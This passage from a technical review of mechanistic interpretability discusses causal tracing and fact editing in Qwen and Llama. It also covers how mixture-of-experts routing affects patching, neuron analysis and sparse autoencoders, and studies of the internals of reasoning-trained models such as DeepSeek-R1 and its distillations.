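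Eight of the 17 models are Qwen models or distillations of them, so they aren't independent cases. A distillation starts from its base model's weights, and the base models come from one developer and probably share much of their training data.

### Why restoration and severing disagree

Choe and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that information can take another route around a severed attention layer, but not around an MLP, which works on one token at a time. I don't think this fully explains the disagreement, because GPT-2 XL's attention allows the same alternative routes and severing it still caused a 31% drop.

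If the information has other routes, no single attention layer is necessary, and the test should show only a small drop.

Restoring a component also tests whether it is sufficient, while severing it tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the sufficient components can differ greatly from the necessary ones.

Both results make sense if early attention carries information about the subject's identity and the MLPs use that information to look up the fact. Restoring attention would then give the MLPs that information, and severing the MLPs would remove the lookup. In ROME's terms, attention would help build the key, while the MLPs would still hold the value.

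Attention could do this by merging the tokens of a long name. Choe and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and Qwen's early attention still stood out, so merging can't be the only cause. But a head can also attend from a token to itself and write a second copy of the token's identity into the residual stream, and restoring that copy would undo part of the noise. A more direct test would restore the clean attention output while holding the later MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. If this stopped the model from recovering the answer, attention would be working through the MLPs.

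### What could set Qwen apart

Llama 3.2 1B shows the same recall pattern as GPT-2 XL, even though it differs in using rotary positions, gated MLPs and grouped-query attention. Qwen2.5 also has all three features, so they can't explain on their own why its pattern differs. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of heads and vocabulary size, and none of them predicted where recall was concentrated.

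Qwen2.5 does add bias terms, which are learned constants, to its queries, keys and values, and Llama doesn't. GPT-2 has such terms too, so having them isn't enough, although the ones on Qwen's queries and keys are large. The value biases can't carry facts. Attention weights add up to one, so a value bias $b_V$ contributes the same vector whatever the head attends to:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(\hat{x}_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\hat{x}_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O$$

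Adding noise to the subject doesn't change the last term, so that term can't explain the restoration result. Zeroing attention does remove the term, so the knockout also removes a constant that Qwen's later layers always receive. Llama has no such constant. Replacing attention's output with its average would avoid this problem. The query and key biases could still matter by changing where heads attend.

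Training data could also explain the difference between models, and so could the noise. Choe and colleagues scaled the noise to the spread of each model's subject embeddings, but the same multiple may disrupt one model more than another. Researchers can avoid noise by swapping in a different real subject. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested both methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts for the swaps. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of attention and MLPs in Qwen2.5 using swapped subjects.

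### Tracing and neuron experiments in other studies

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B with the same kind of noise but on several hundred facts per model. In both, the early site at the last subject token depended mainly on MLPs. Qwen also had an early attention effect, which Park and Jo call secondary.

They also traced two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Dream, which its developers initialised from Qwen2.5, also has the secondary attention effect. LLaDA, trained from scratch, has the early MLP site but not the attention effect. The attention effect therefore seems to come from Qwen's weights, while the MLP site appears, more weakly, even in a model trained on a different task.

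Gemma fits the MLP account too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B and found that the effects of severing MLPs and severing attention differed most in layers 3 to 10.

The most specific evidence about Qwen's MLPs comes from single neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for the neuron that responded most consistently to each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the "Barack Obama" neuron by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump was still 0.996.

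They then replaced an entity's name with "X", gave that token an average entity representation, and activated the entity's neurons. The table shows how many neurons passed the suppression test, and for how many of the corresponding entities activation restored enough of the right answer.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
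| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

The effect is clearest in Qwen, but we would expect the opposite ranking if Qwen kept its facts mainly in attention and Llama in MLPs. Llama may spread the same work over more neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain the ranking. Their activation results are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best strength for each entity.

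Attention can still contribute facts at other points. In GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 7B, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found heads in the middle and deep layers that move the subject to the end of the prompt, and some that convert it directly into the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several types of attention head and the MLPs each add to the right answer's score. These heads act later in the model than the early attention that Choe and colleagues identified in Qwen.

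### Editing facts in Qwen

Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLPs, but they didn't edit any models. Park and Jo did, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over the MLPs of several layers. After they edited 500 facts at once, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer for all 500 and Llama 3 8B for 494. They had chosen the layers using the same 500 facts, which slightly inflates the result. On a separate dataset, the success rate in Qwen fell from 100% for one-token answers to 95% for four-token answers, while in Llama it fell from 98% to 89%.

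Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4 of Llama's 32, but in layers 7 to 10 of Qwen's 28. Someone who used Llama's layer numbers to edit Qwen could get worse results and wrongly take them as evidence against the MLP account.

These figures count only prompts worded like the one used for the edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which edits succeeded less often when researchers asked natural questions or made edits one after another. Edits can also leave the old fact partly in place. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) traced the return of old answers to attention in later layers, which made those answers more probable again.

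Questions that combine an edited fact with another one are harder still. *ACE* (2025), which edits additional layers to handle such questions, found Qwen3-8B more sensitive than GPT-J to the number of layers edited. MLP-only methods already make simple edits to Qwen2.5-7B almost perfectly, but updating attention as well might help in these harder cases. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) proposes a method that edits attention and MLP modules in proportion to their measured contribution, and reports better accuracy and generalisation.

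### Why tracing is a poor guide to editing

Knowing exactly where tracing effects occur might not show which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing effects with the success of edits. Tracing effects explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

Tracing results can also change with the wording of a prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a layer traced with a single prompt is weak evidence of where a model recalls a fact.

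Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested 2,000 facts per model and replaced subjects with other real ones instead of adding noise. They froze the subject's representation at one layer and passed it unchanged to all later layers. On average, the representation was enough for a correct answer by about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen3.

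Next, Hochman and colleagues searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject. Most facts needed several layers, and 33% of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer in between. For more than 80% of facts in both models, they found a different set that also worked when they let the search continue into deeper layers. They propose that an edit succeeds by changing a step that the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored there.

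Their method treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate attention from MLPs. They also don't know whether the models use the alternative layers in normal operation. But if recall takes several steps and has backups, then restoring, severing and blocking can each identify a different part of it, as they did in Qwen2.5. For editing, it is safer to follow Park and Jo, who tried every window of four layers in the model they were editing and kept the one where edits worked best.

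## Mixture-of-experts layers

Causal tracing treats the MLP in each layer as a single component. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters while hardly increasing the computation per token. For interpretability, the main difference from GPT-2 is that which components run depends on the text.

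### How a router picks experts

A small learned matrix, the router, gives every expert a score. If $x$ is the normalised residual stream at a token and $w_i$ is the router's vector for expert $i$, a typical MoE layer computes

$$s_i = w_i\cdot x, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here $T$ contains the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, which is usually a gated MLP. Some models, including Qwen3, rescale the chosen weights so they add up to one.

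Suppose $k=2$ and a token's three highest scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. After rescaling, the layer adds 0.525 times the first expert's output and 0.475 times the second's to the residual stream. The third expert doesn't run, although its score is nearly as high.

The table gives the developers' figures for four models, with rounded parameter counts. A shared expert processes every token, whatever the router does.

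| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 7 billion | 1 billion | 64 | 8 | None |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 | None |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 128 | 8 | None |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 |

Without a correction, training tends to produce a router that sends most tokens to a few experts. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, for example by adding a penalty for uneven use.

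### Neurons that never ran

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) shows that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which every neuron outside the chosen experts outputs zero. Each layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, for a total of 90,112 neurons. Only 5,632 of them run for any one token.

When a GPT-2 neuron's activation is near zero, the token didn't match the neuron's input direction. In an MoE model, the activation may be zero only because the router sent the token to other experts, and the neuron might have responded strongly if its expert had run.

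Sparse routing affects mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's output with its average. If the router used OLMoE's experts equally, each would process one token in eight. A neuron's average over all tokens would then be an eighth of its average over the tokens its expert processes, so mean ablation would be almost the same as zeroing the neuron. Averaging over only the tokens that reach the expert avoids this problem.

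### When a patch changes the routing

Suppose a researcher patches an activation in an earlier layer, and this raises the third expert's score from 1.8 to 1.95. The layer now runs the third expert instead of the second, with a weight of 0.512 on the first expert and 0.488 on the third. If the second expert's output would add 2 logits to the right answer and the third's would subtract 2, the swap changes the contribution to that answer from +0.95 to −0.98. Raising the score by 0.09 instead of 0.15 would have changed nothing in this layer.

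Attribution patching misses this jump because the slope at the starting point contains no information about the coming swap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured the resulting error in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced a chosen expert with an unchosen one in two or three layers at once. They then compared gradient-based estimates with the measured change in the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest rival. The table shows the average error of the best gradient method, which uses slopes and second derivatives at five points along the way.

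| Model | Later routers free to change | Later routers held to their original experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.0553 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |

Nearly all of the error therefore comes from swaps in later layers. The swaps contribute little to the average size of the effects, which remained more than 90% as large when the later routers were fixed. Using twenty points instead of five hardly helped.

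Xu and colleagues then added an estimate of what the swaps do. This reduced the error by 60% to 63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% in Gemma 4, depending on the questions. In Qwen3.6, the method also found 79% of the five most influential combinations, up from 63%. But the correction currently takes more computation than making the replacements and measuring the result.

MIB ranked circuit-finding methods using four dense models, and these results are a reason to retest those rankings on mixture-of-experts models. The integrated-gradients methods that did best in MIB also add up slopes, so they can miss the jumps.

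Researchers can avoid the jumps by holding every router to its original choice of experts. This shows what a component contributes through those experts, but it isn't what the model would compute after the change. If researchers leave the routers free, the measured effect includes any swaps between experts. The two methods measure different effects, so a study has to state which it used.

### Are experts natural units of explanation?

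Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that each expert has one describable job, so researchers can explain an MoE layer by listing its experts, without analysing thousands of neurons or training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each expert, they gave a language model the passages where the expert wrote the largest vectors into the residual stream and asked for a one-sentence description. A second language model then used the description to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were.

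Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in selected layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most descriptions of the experts had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. One OLMoE expert continues chemical terms after fragments such as "amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A Qwen3 expert responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks and don't cover broad subjects such as biology.

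They also sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In the late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters. This is weak evidence that experts perform narrow tasks, because using more clusters almost always increases the measure, whatever the experts do.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They used SAE features to predict when the routers in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE choose each expert. They took the 20 most useful features for each expert and grouped the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled only one subject, all 20 of its features would fall in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall in about 17. The average was 11.3 clusters per expert in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer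 15 of OLMoE. One expert responded to both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

This is good evidence against the idea that each expert handles one subject, but weaker evidence against the idea that each handles one task. An expert that closed brackets in many kinds of text could have features in many clusters, because the clusters reflect the meaning of the descriptions rather than what the expert does. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that need similar processing.

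They also tested the descriptions from both methods on the same passages.

| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features that predict the routing | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Herbst and colleagues' method scored far below their reported 0.8 in the later test, mainly because the two tests differ. Half the passages in the original test were positive, so answering yes every time would score 0.67. In the later test, 15% were positive, and the same strategy would score 0.26. The original test also used passages where the expert was most active, while the later one used any passage where the router chose it. A single sentence may therefore describe the passages that activate an expert most without describing the rest of the passages it processes.

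### From features back to experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, started from features and asked which experts produce them. They trained an SAE with about a million features on the combined output of an MoE layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If feature $i$ is active, and the SAE reads it along direction $r_i$ with bias $b_i$, its activation divides exactly between the chosen experts:

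$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{j\in T} g_j\,\big(r_i\cdot E_j(x)\big)$$

In layer 30, the largest of the eight router weights averaged 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. The router weights alone therefore don't explain this concentration. Zhuo and colleagues called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the feature's positive contributions on average. By this standard, 62% of features had one dominant expert and another 23% had two. The pattern was similar in layers 4 and 46.

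The features revealed separate experts for Java and for front-end web code, a finer division than "programming". But another of the clearest examples is an expert that covers both geography and weather. The labels come from the most frequent words in descriptions of up to 2,000 features per expert, so they show an expert's main themes but can hide many unrelated ones.

These findings are compatible with those from gpt-oss. Most features come mainly from one or two experts, but with a million features and 128 experts, each expert must produce thousands of them. It is therefore useful to look for a feature's source in individual experts, but a label for an expert poorly describes the full range of what it does.

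Disabling experts, or forcing tokens through them, gives more direct evidence of their effects. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that disabling one expert in a model with a specially designed router lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), forcing tokens through the experts typically used for a format changed the text the model wrote. Forcing them through the experts typically used for a concept made related words more probable but left the text largely unchanged.

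Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences in which a particular OLMoE expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word's score. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. The expert didn't run on 80% of the control sentences, which is below the 87.5% expected if the router selected 8 of 64 experts at random. The test suggests that the descriptions predict routing, but it doesn't show that the model needs these experts to produce the words.

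### Superposition in experts

Experts might still be easier to interpret internally than dense MLPs, because features in different experts don't have to share the same dimensions. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference when two such features occur together, and it makes individual neurons respond to unrelated things.

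Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) toy models that compress 100 artificial features and reconstruct them. The dense model had 20 hidden dimensions. The MoE models divided the same 20 between 4, 10 or 20 experts, and each ran a similar fraction of its experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as the number of experts rose. The MoE models reconstructed the features slightly less well than the dense model, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

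Dense toy models switch abruptly between ignoring a feature, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition as the feature becomes rarer or more important. Chaudhari and colleagues found that these changes were mostly gradual in MoE models. But their models reconstructed independent artificial features rather than modelling language, so the results may not apply to large models.

An expert can have less superposition and still handle several subjects. Lasy and colleagues argue that training should favour putting unrelated features in the same expert. Herbs and C code rarely occur together, so their features can share neurons with little interference, whereas features of one subject often occur together and would interfere more. Load balancing may also separate related tokens. When a training batch contains few subjects, it penalises sending all the tokens of one subject to the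 same expert. This argument seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens probably contain many subjects.

Herbst and colleagues compared 12 real MoE and dense models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on 1 to 64 neurons from one expert or dense MLP. MoE models often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense models needed more. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with seven times as many active parameters. Among the MoE models, Mixtral 8x7B, which activates 2 of 8 experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128.

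The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. It uses the best component for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, compared with 32 MLPs in OLMo-7B. It also tests an expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, so the router has already partly separated examples of the concept from other tokens. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert were examples of the concept, a classifier that labelled every token as an example would have an F1 score of 0.95. The comparison would be fairer if it searched an equally large set of neuron groups in the dense model and balanced the examples within each expert.

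*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that experts often represent a feature with a combination of a few neurons, though the evidence is a handful of manually inspected examples. Some concepts probably have a dedicated neuron in an expert.

### One dictionary or one per expert

SAEs already work on MoE models to some extent. Lasy and colleagues used SAEs with 131,072 features in five of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers to predict which experts the router would select. Their predictions had an average F1 of 0.73. The features were less useful where the SAE reconstructed the activations poorly. In layer 16, where the SAEs missed 19% to 23% of the variation, individual neurons predicted the routing better than SAE features did.

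An SAE trained on a layer's combined output can find features that several experts produce together. Training a separate SAE for each expert shows which expert each feature comes from, but several of these SAEs may learn the same feature.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. Each token could use only the dictionaries of the eight experts the router chose for it. They trained the dictionaries on the experts' individual outputs, both as an SAE and as a transcoder. One control assigned dictionaries by an expert's rank in the router's scores, and another shuffled which dictionary belonged to which expert for each sequence. The table shows the share of variance explained.

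| How dictionaries are assigned | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| By expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, 8,192 features each | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, 512 features each | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled between experts | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing which expert ran clearly helps, perhaps partly for a geometric reason. An expert with 704 neurons can write in at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions, so its identity narrows down the possible outputs even before the dictionary is trained. The same constraint may partly explain why features in Qwen3 tend to have one or two dominant experts.

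Bistras and Johnson didn't compare their method with one SAE on the combined output, and they didn't test whether people could interpret the features. Until someone does, a whole-layer SAE with its features divided between experts seems the safer choice, because it allows features that span experts and still identifies which experts they come from. A transcoder whose output changes smoothly also can't exactly reproduce the jump in output when a router swaps experts.

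### Tracing facts through experts

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, extended causal tracing to individual experts. They restored part of an MoE layer's clean output at the last token while keeping the routing fixed. They scored each restoration by how much it raised the logit difference between the true answer and a false one.

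| Model | Whole layer restored | One frequently chosen expert restored | That expert's advantage over other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | 0.90 | 0.46 | +0.40 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, layer 19 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

One Qwen3 expert accounts for about half of the layer's effect. Restoring its contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the contribution carries information specific to the fact. But restoring the expert's contribution never made the true answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, and only the pair that the router chose clearly beat random choices, by 0.30 over random pairs. The right unit to analyze was therefore one expert in Qwen3 and a pair in Mixtral, but the models differ in too many ways to say why.

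Attribution graphs, which estimate how components influence one another in producing an output, cover more of the computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* built them from the neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 23 short prompts, including factual recall and arithmetic. It used the Gini index to measure how unevenly influence was distributed among the experts in a layer. The index is 0 if all experts have equal influence and close to 1 if a few have nearly all of it. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.62 if the eight active experts had shared the influence equally. A few experts therefore have most of the influence on a given prompt, even if they do unrelated work on other prompts.

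*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proposes that shared experts do the basic steps, such as recognising "capital" and "Canada", while routed experts retrieve "Ottawa". A shared expert is the closest counterpart to GPT-2's MLP because it runs on every token.

### Dense-model findings in MoE models

In MoE models, researchers have tested findings about attention heads more directly than findings about MLPs. Yongzhong Xu, for example, has ablated induction heads in OLMoE.

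| Finding from dense models | Evidence from MoE models | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy what followed an earlier token | Ablations in OLMoE | How much of the damage comes from changed routing |
| Several types of head combine to do IOI | Ablations in OLMoE, where the importance of each type differs from Pythia | Which experts take part |
| MLPs at the subject's last token recall facts | Experts affect the answer at the prompt's last token in Qwen3 and Mixtral | Whether experts do the same at the subject |
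| Some neurons have one clear role | Single neurons in experts often identify a concept | Whether GPT-2's neuron families recur |
| SAE features help explain a model's activations | SAEs on OLMoE, gpt-oss and Qwen3 | Whether the features cause the outputs their labels suggest |
| Gradient estimates can replace exact patching | Large errors in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 when experts change | Which method finds circuits best |

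## Models trained to reason

Training a model to reason doesn't change its architecture, unlike adding grouped-query attention, gated MLPs or routers. DeepSeek-R1 has the same layers, attention and experts as DeepSeek V3, but it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A GPT-2 finding that holds in V3 could still fail in R1 because the extra training may have changed the components. Or the components may be the same but explain less, because the answer now depends on a long text that the model wrote first.

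### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to the base version of V3 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The training problems were in maths, coding and logic, and a program could check the answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags, whatever the reasoning contained.

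The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the 16 answers with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, within limits that keep each update small. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

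DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 problems each, and the model produced about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and partway through training it suddenly started writing "wait" far more often when it went back over its working. DeepSeek had given it no examples of this, although V3's original training text may have contained some.

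R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a selection of the model's answers mixed with other text, and finished with more reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that the third stage used about 800,000 samples.

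### The distilled versions

At 671 billion parameters, R1 is too large for most research groups to study. DeepSeek used 800,000 of R1's samples to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In this supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model learns to predict R1's text token by token, much as it learned to predict web text, and never gets a reward for solving a problem. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek found fine-tuning on R1's samples worked better than applying R1's reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

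The R1 distillations have familiar architectures and can run on modest hardware, so much of the interpretability work on reasoning uses them. But a model that learned to imitate R1's reasoning may differ internally from one that developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. If so, results from the distillations might not apply to models trained that way.

### One answer from thousands of predictions

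The IOI circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses a single token. A reasoning model's answer $a$ to a question $q$ depends on every token of the reasoning $r$ that comes before it:

$$P(a\mid q) = \sum_r P(a\mid q,r)\,\prod_t P(r_t\mid q,\, r_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write, and the product multiplies the probabilities of that text's tokens. Activation patching at one position explains one factor in one of these products.

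A small effect on one token can also become a large effect on the answer if it is repeated at many tokens. Suppose a model gets a problem right 80% of the time if it writes "Wait" at least once and 40% of the time otherwise. It has 20 chances to write the word, with a 5% probability at each, so it gets the problem right 66% of the time. If a patch raises the probability to 10% at one of these points, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. If a component has the same effect at all 20 points, accuracy rises to 75%.

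Attribution patching is also limited because it relies on gradients, which can't pass through the random sampling of each token. It can therefore estimate effects only as far as the next token.

Nanda argued in 2025 that many interpretability methods need a major rethink for reasoning models, because most of those methods study a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network that gives one prediction. He compared a model's written reasoning to a scratchpad. The model can hold little in memory by itself, so it may write things down there, but it doesn't have to rely on them.

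### Resampling one sentence at a time

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, used a different unit of analysis, the sentence. It studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The sample contained one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and the 20 answers averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

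To measure how much a sentence $S$ matters, they did the following:

1. They kept the text up to and including $S$ and let the model finish 100 times.
2. They cut the text just before $S$ and let the model write a different continuation 100 times.
3. From the second set, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence $T$ differed in meaning from $S$, as judged by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.
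4. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

If $A$ is the final answer with $S$ in place and $A'$ the answer without it, the sentence's counterfactual importance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

This is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they move apart.

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that return to an earlier step, had the highest importance, and sentences that carry out a calculation had less. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking, with calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues point out that a plan may already determine the calculations that follow it, so their importance should be attributed to the plan.

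One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a correct final answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rises sharply in sentence 13, when the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first. The older method, which forces an answer at that point, misses the turning point because the model hasn't yet done the conversion and its accuracy is zero.

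This kind of analysis takes a lot of compute, since 20 answers need almost 290,000 continuations at 100 per sentence. It can also miss an important sentence if the model would generate the same point a little later anyway, just as ablating GPT-2's name-mover heads has little effect when backup heads take over.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave a similar ranking of sentence types, but both models learned to reason by imitating R1, which weakens this support. The importance of plans and doubts could be a property of R1's writing that both models copied. Running the same procedure on a model trained only by reinforcement learning would help settle this.

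### Heads that attend to key sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for the mechanism, with methods closer to those used on GPT-2. They averaged each head's attention over pairs of sentences and looked for heads that concentrate on a few distant earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The same heads tended to behave this way on different problems, and they attended most to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks.

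Reasoning training might create receiver heads. When the researchers gave the same texts to the reasoning and base Qwen models, the reasoning model's receiver heads attended to the most prominent sentences about 1.8 times as strongly as the base model's did. But they found no such difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base, and they call the conclusion tenuous.

Ablation gives limited causal support. The table shows accuracy on 32 problems, with the control heads drawn from the same layers.

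| Heads ablated, of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| 256 | 49% | 53% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

The difference was statistically significant only when 512 heads were removed, which is over a quarter of the model's attention heads. In GPT-2 small, 26 heads account for most of the model's performance on the IOI task. Receiver heads may matter for reasoning, but they aren't a compact circuit for it.

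### How many weights change

How well findings about a base model apply after it is trained to reason depends partly on how much the training changes the model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared weights before and after reinforcement learning for ten models and seven algorithms, including GRPO, and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights changed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range and finds that supervised fine-tuning changes about 85% to 95% of weights. By this measure, distillation by supervised fine-tuning should alter a model far more than reinforcement learning does.

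These figures don't show that the circuits stay the same. Five per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, nearly three times as many as GPT-2 small has. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes in nearly every weight matrix, so researchers can't assume most layers are untouched. The changes to almost every matrix were also close to full rank, so together they can affect nearly any direction in the matrix's input or output space.

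But a much simpler change may be enough. In an earlier experiment, Ward and colleagues recovered 73% to 90% of the gain in reasoning performance by adding only a rank-1 update (the product of one column and one row of numbers) to weight matrices. The number of changed weights is therefore a rough guide to how much of the mechanism is new.

### Steering a base model to reason

A more direct approach is to leave the base model's weights unchanged and test whether it can already reason when its internal activations are steered. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this with nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to reason. The 2026 conference version includes four models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to base Qwen2.5 models.

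They first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with only 5 to 15 features on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Each feature corresponds to a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained a vector for each kind of step. Adding this vector to the base model's residual stream makes that model more likely to write the token the reasoning model would write.

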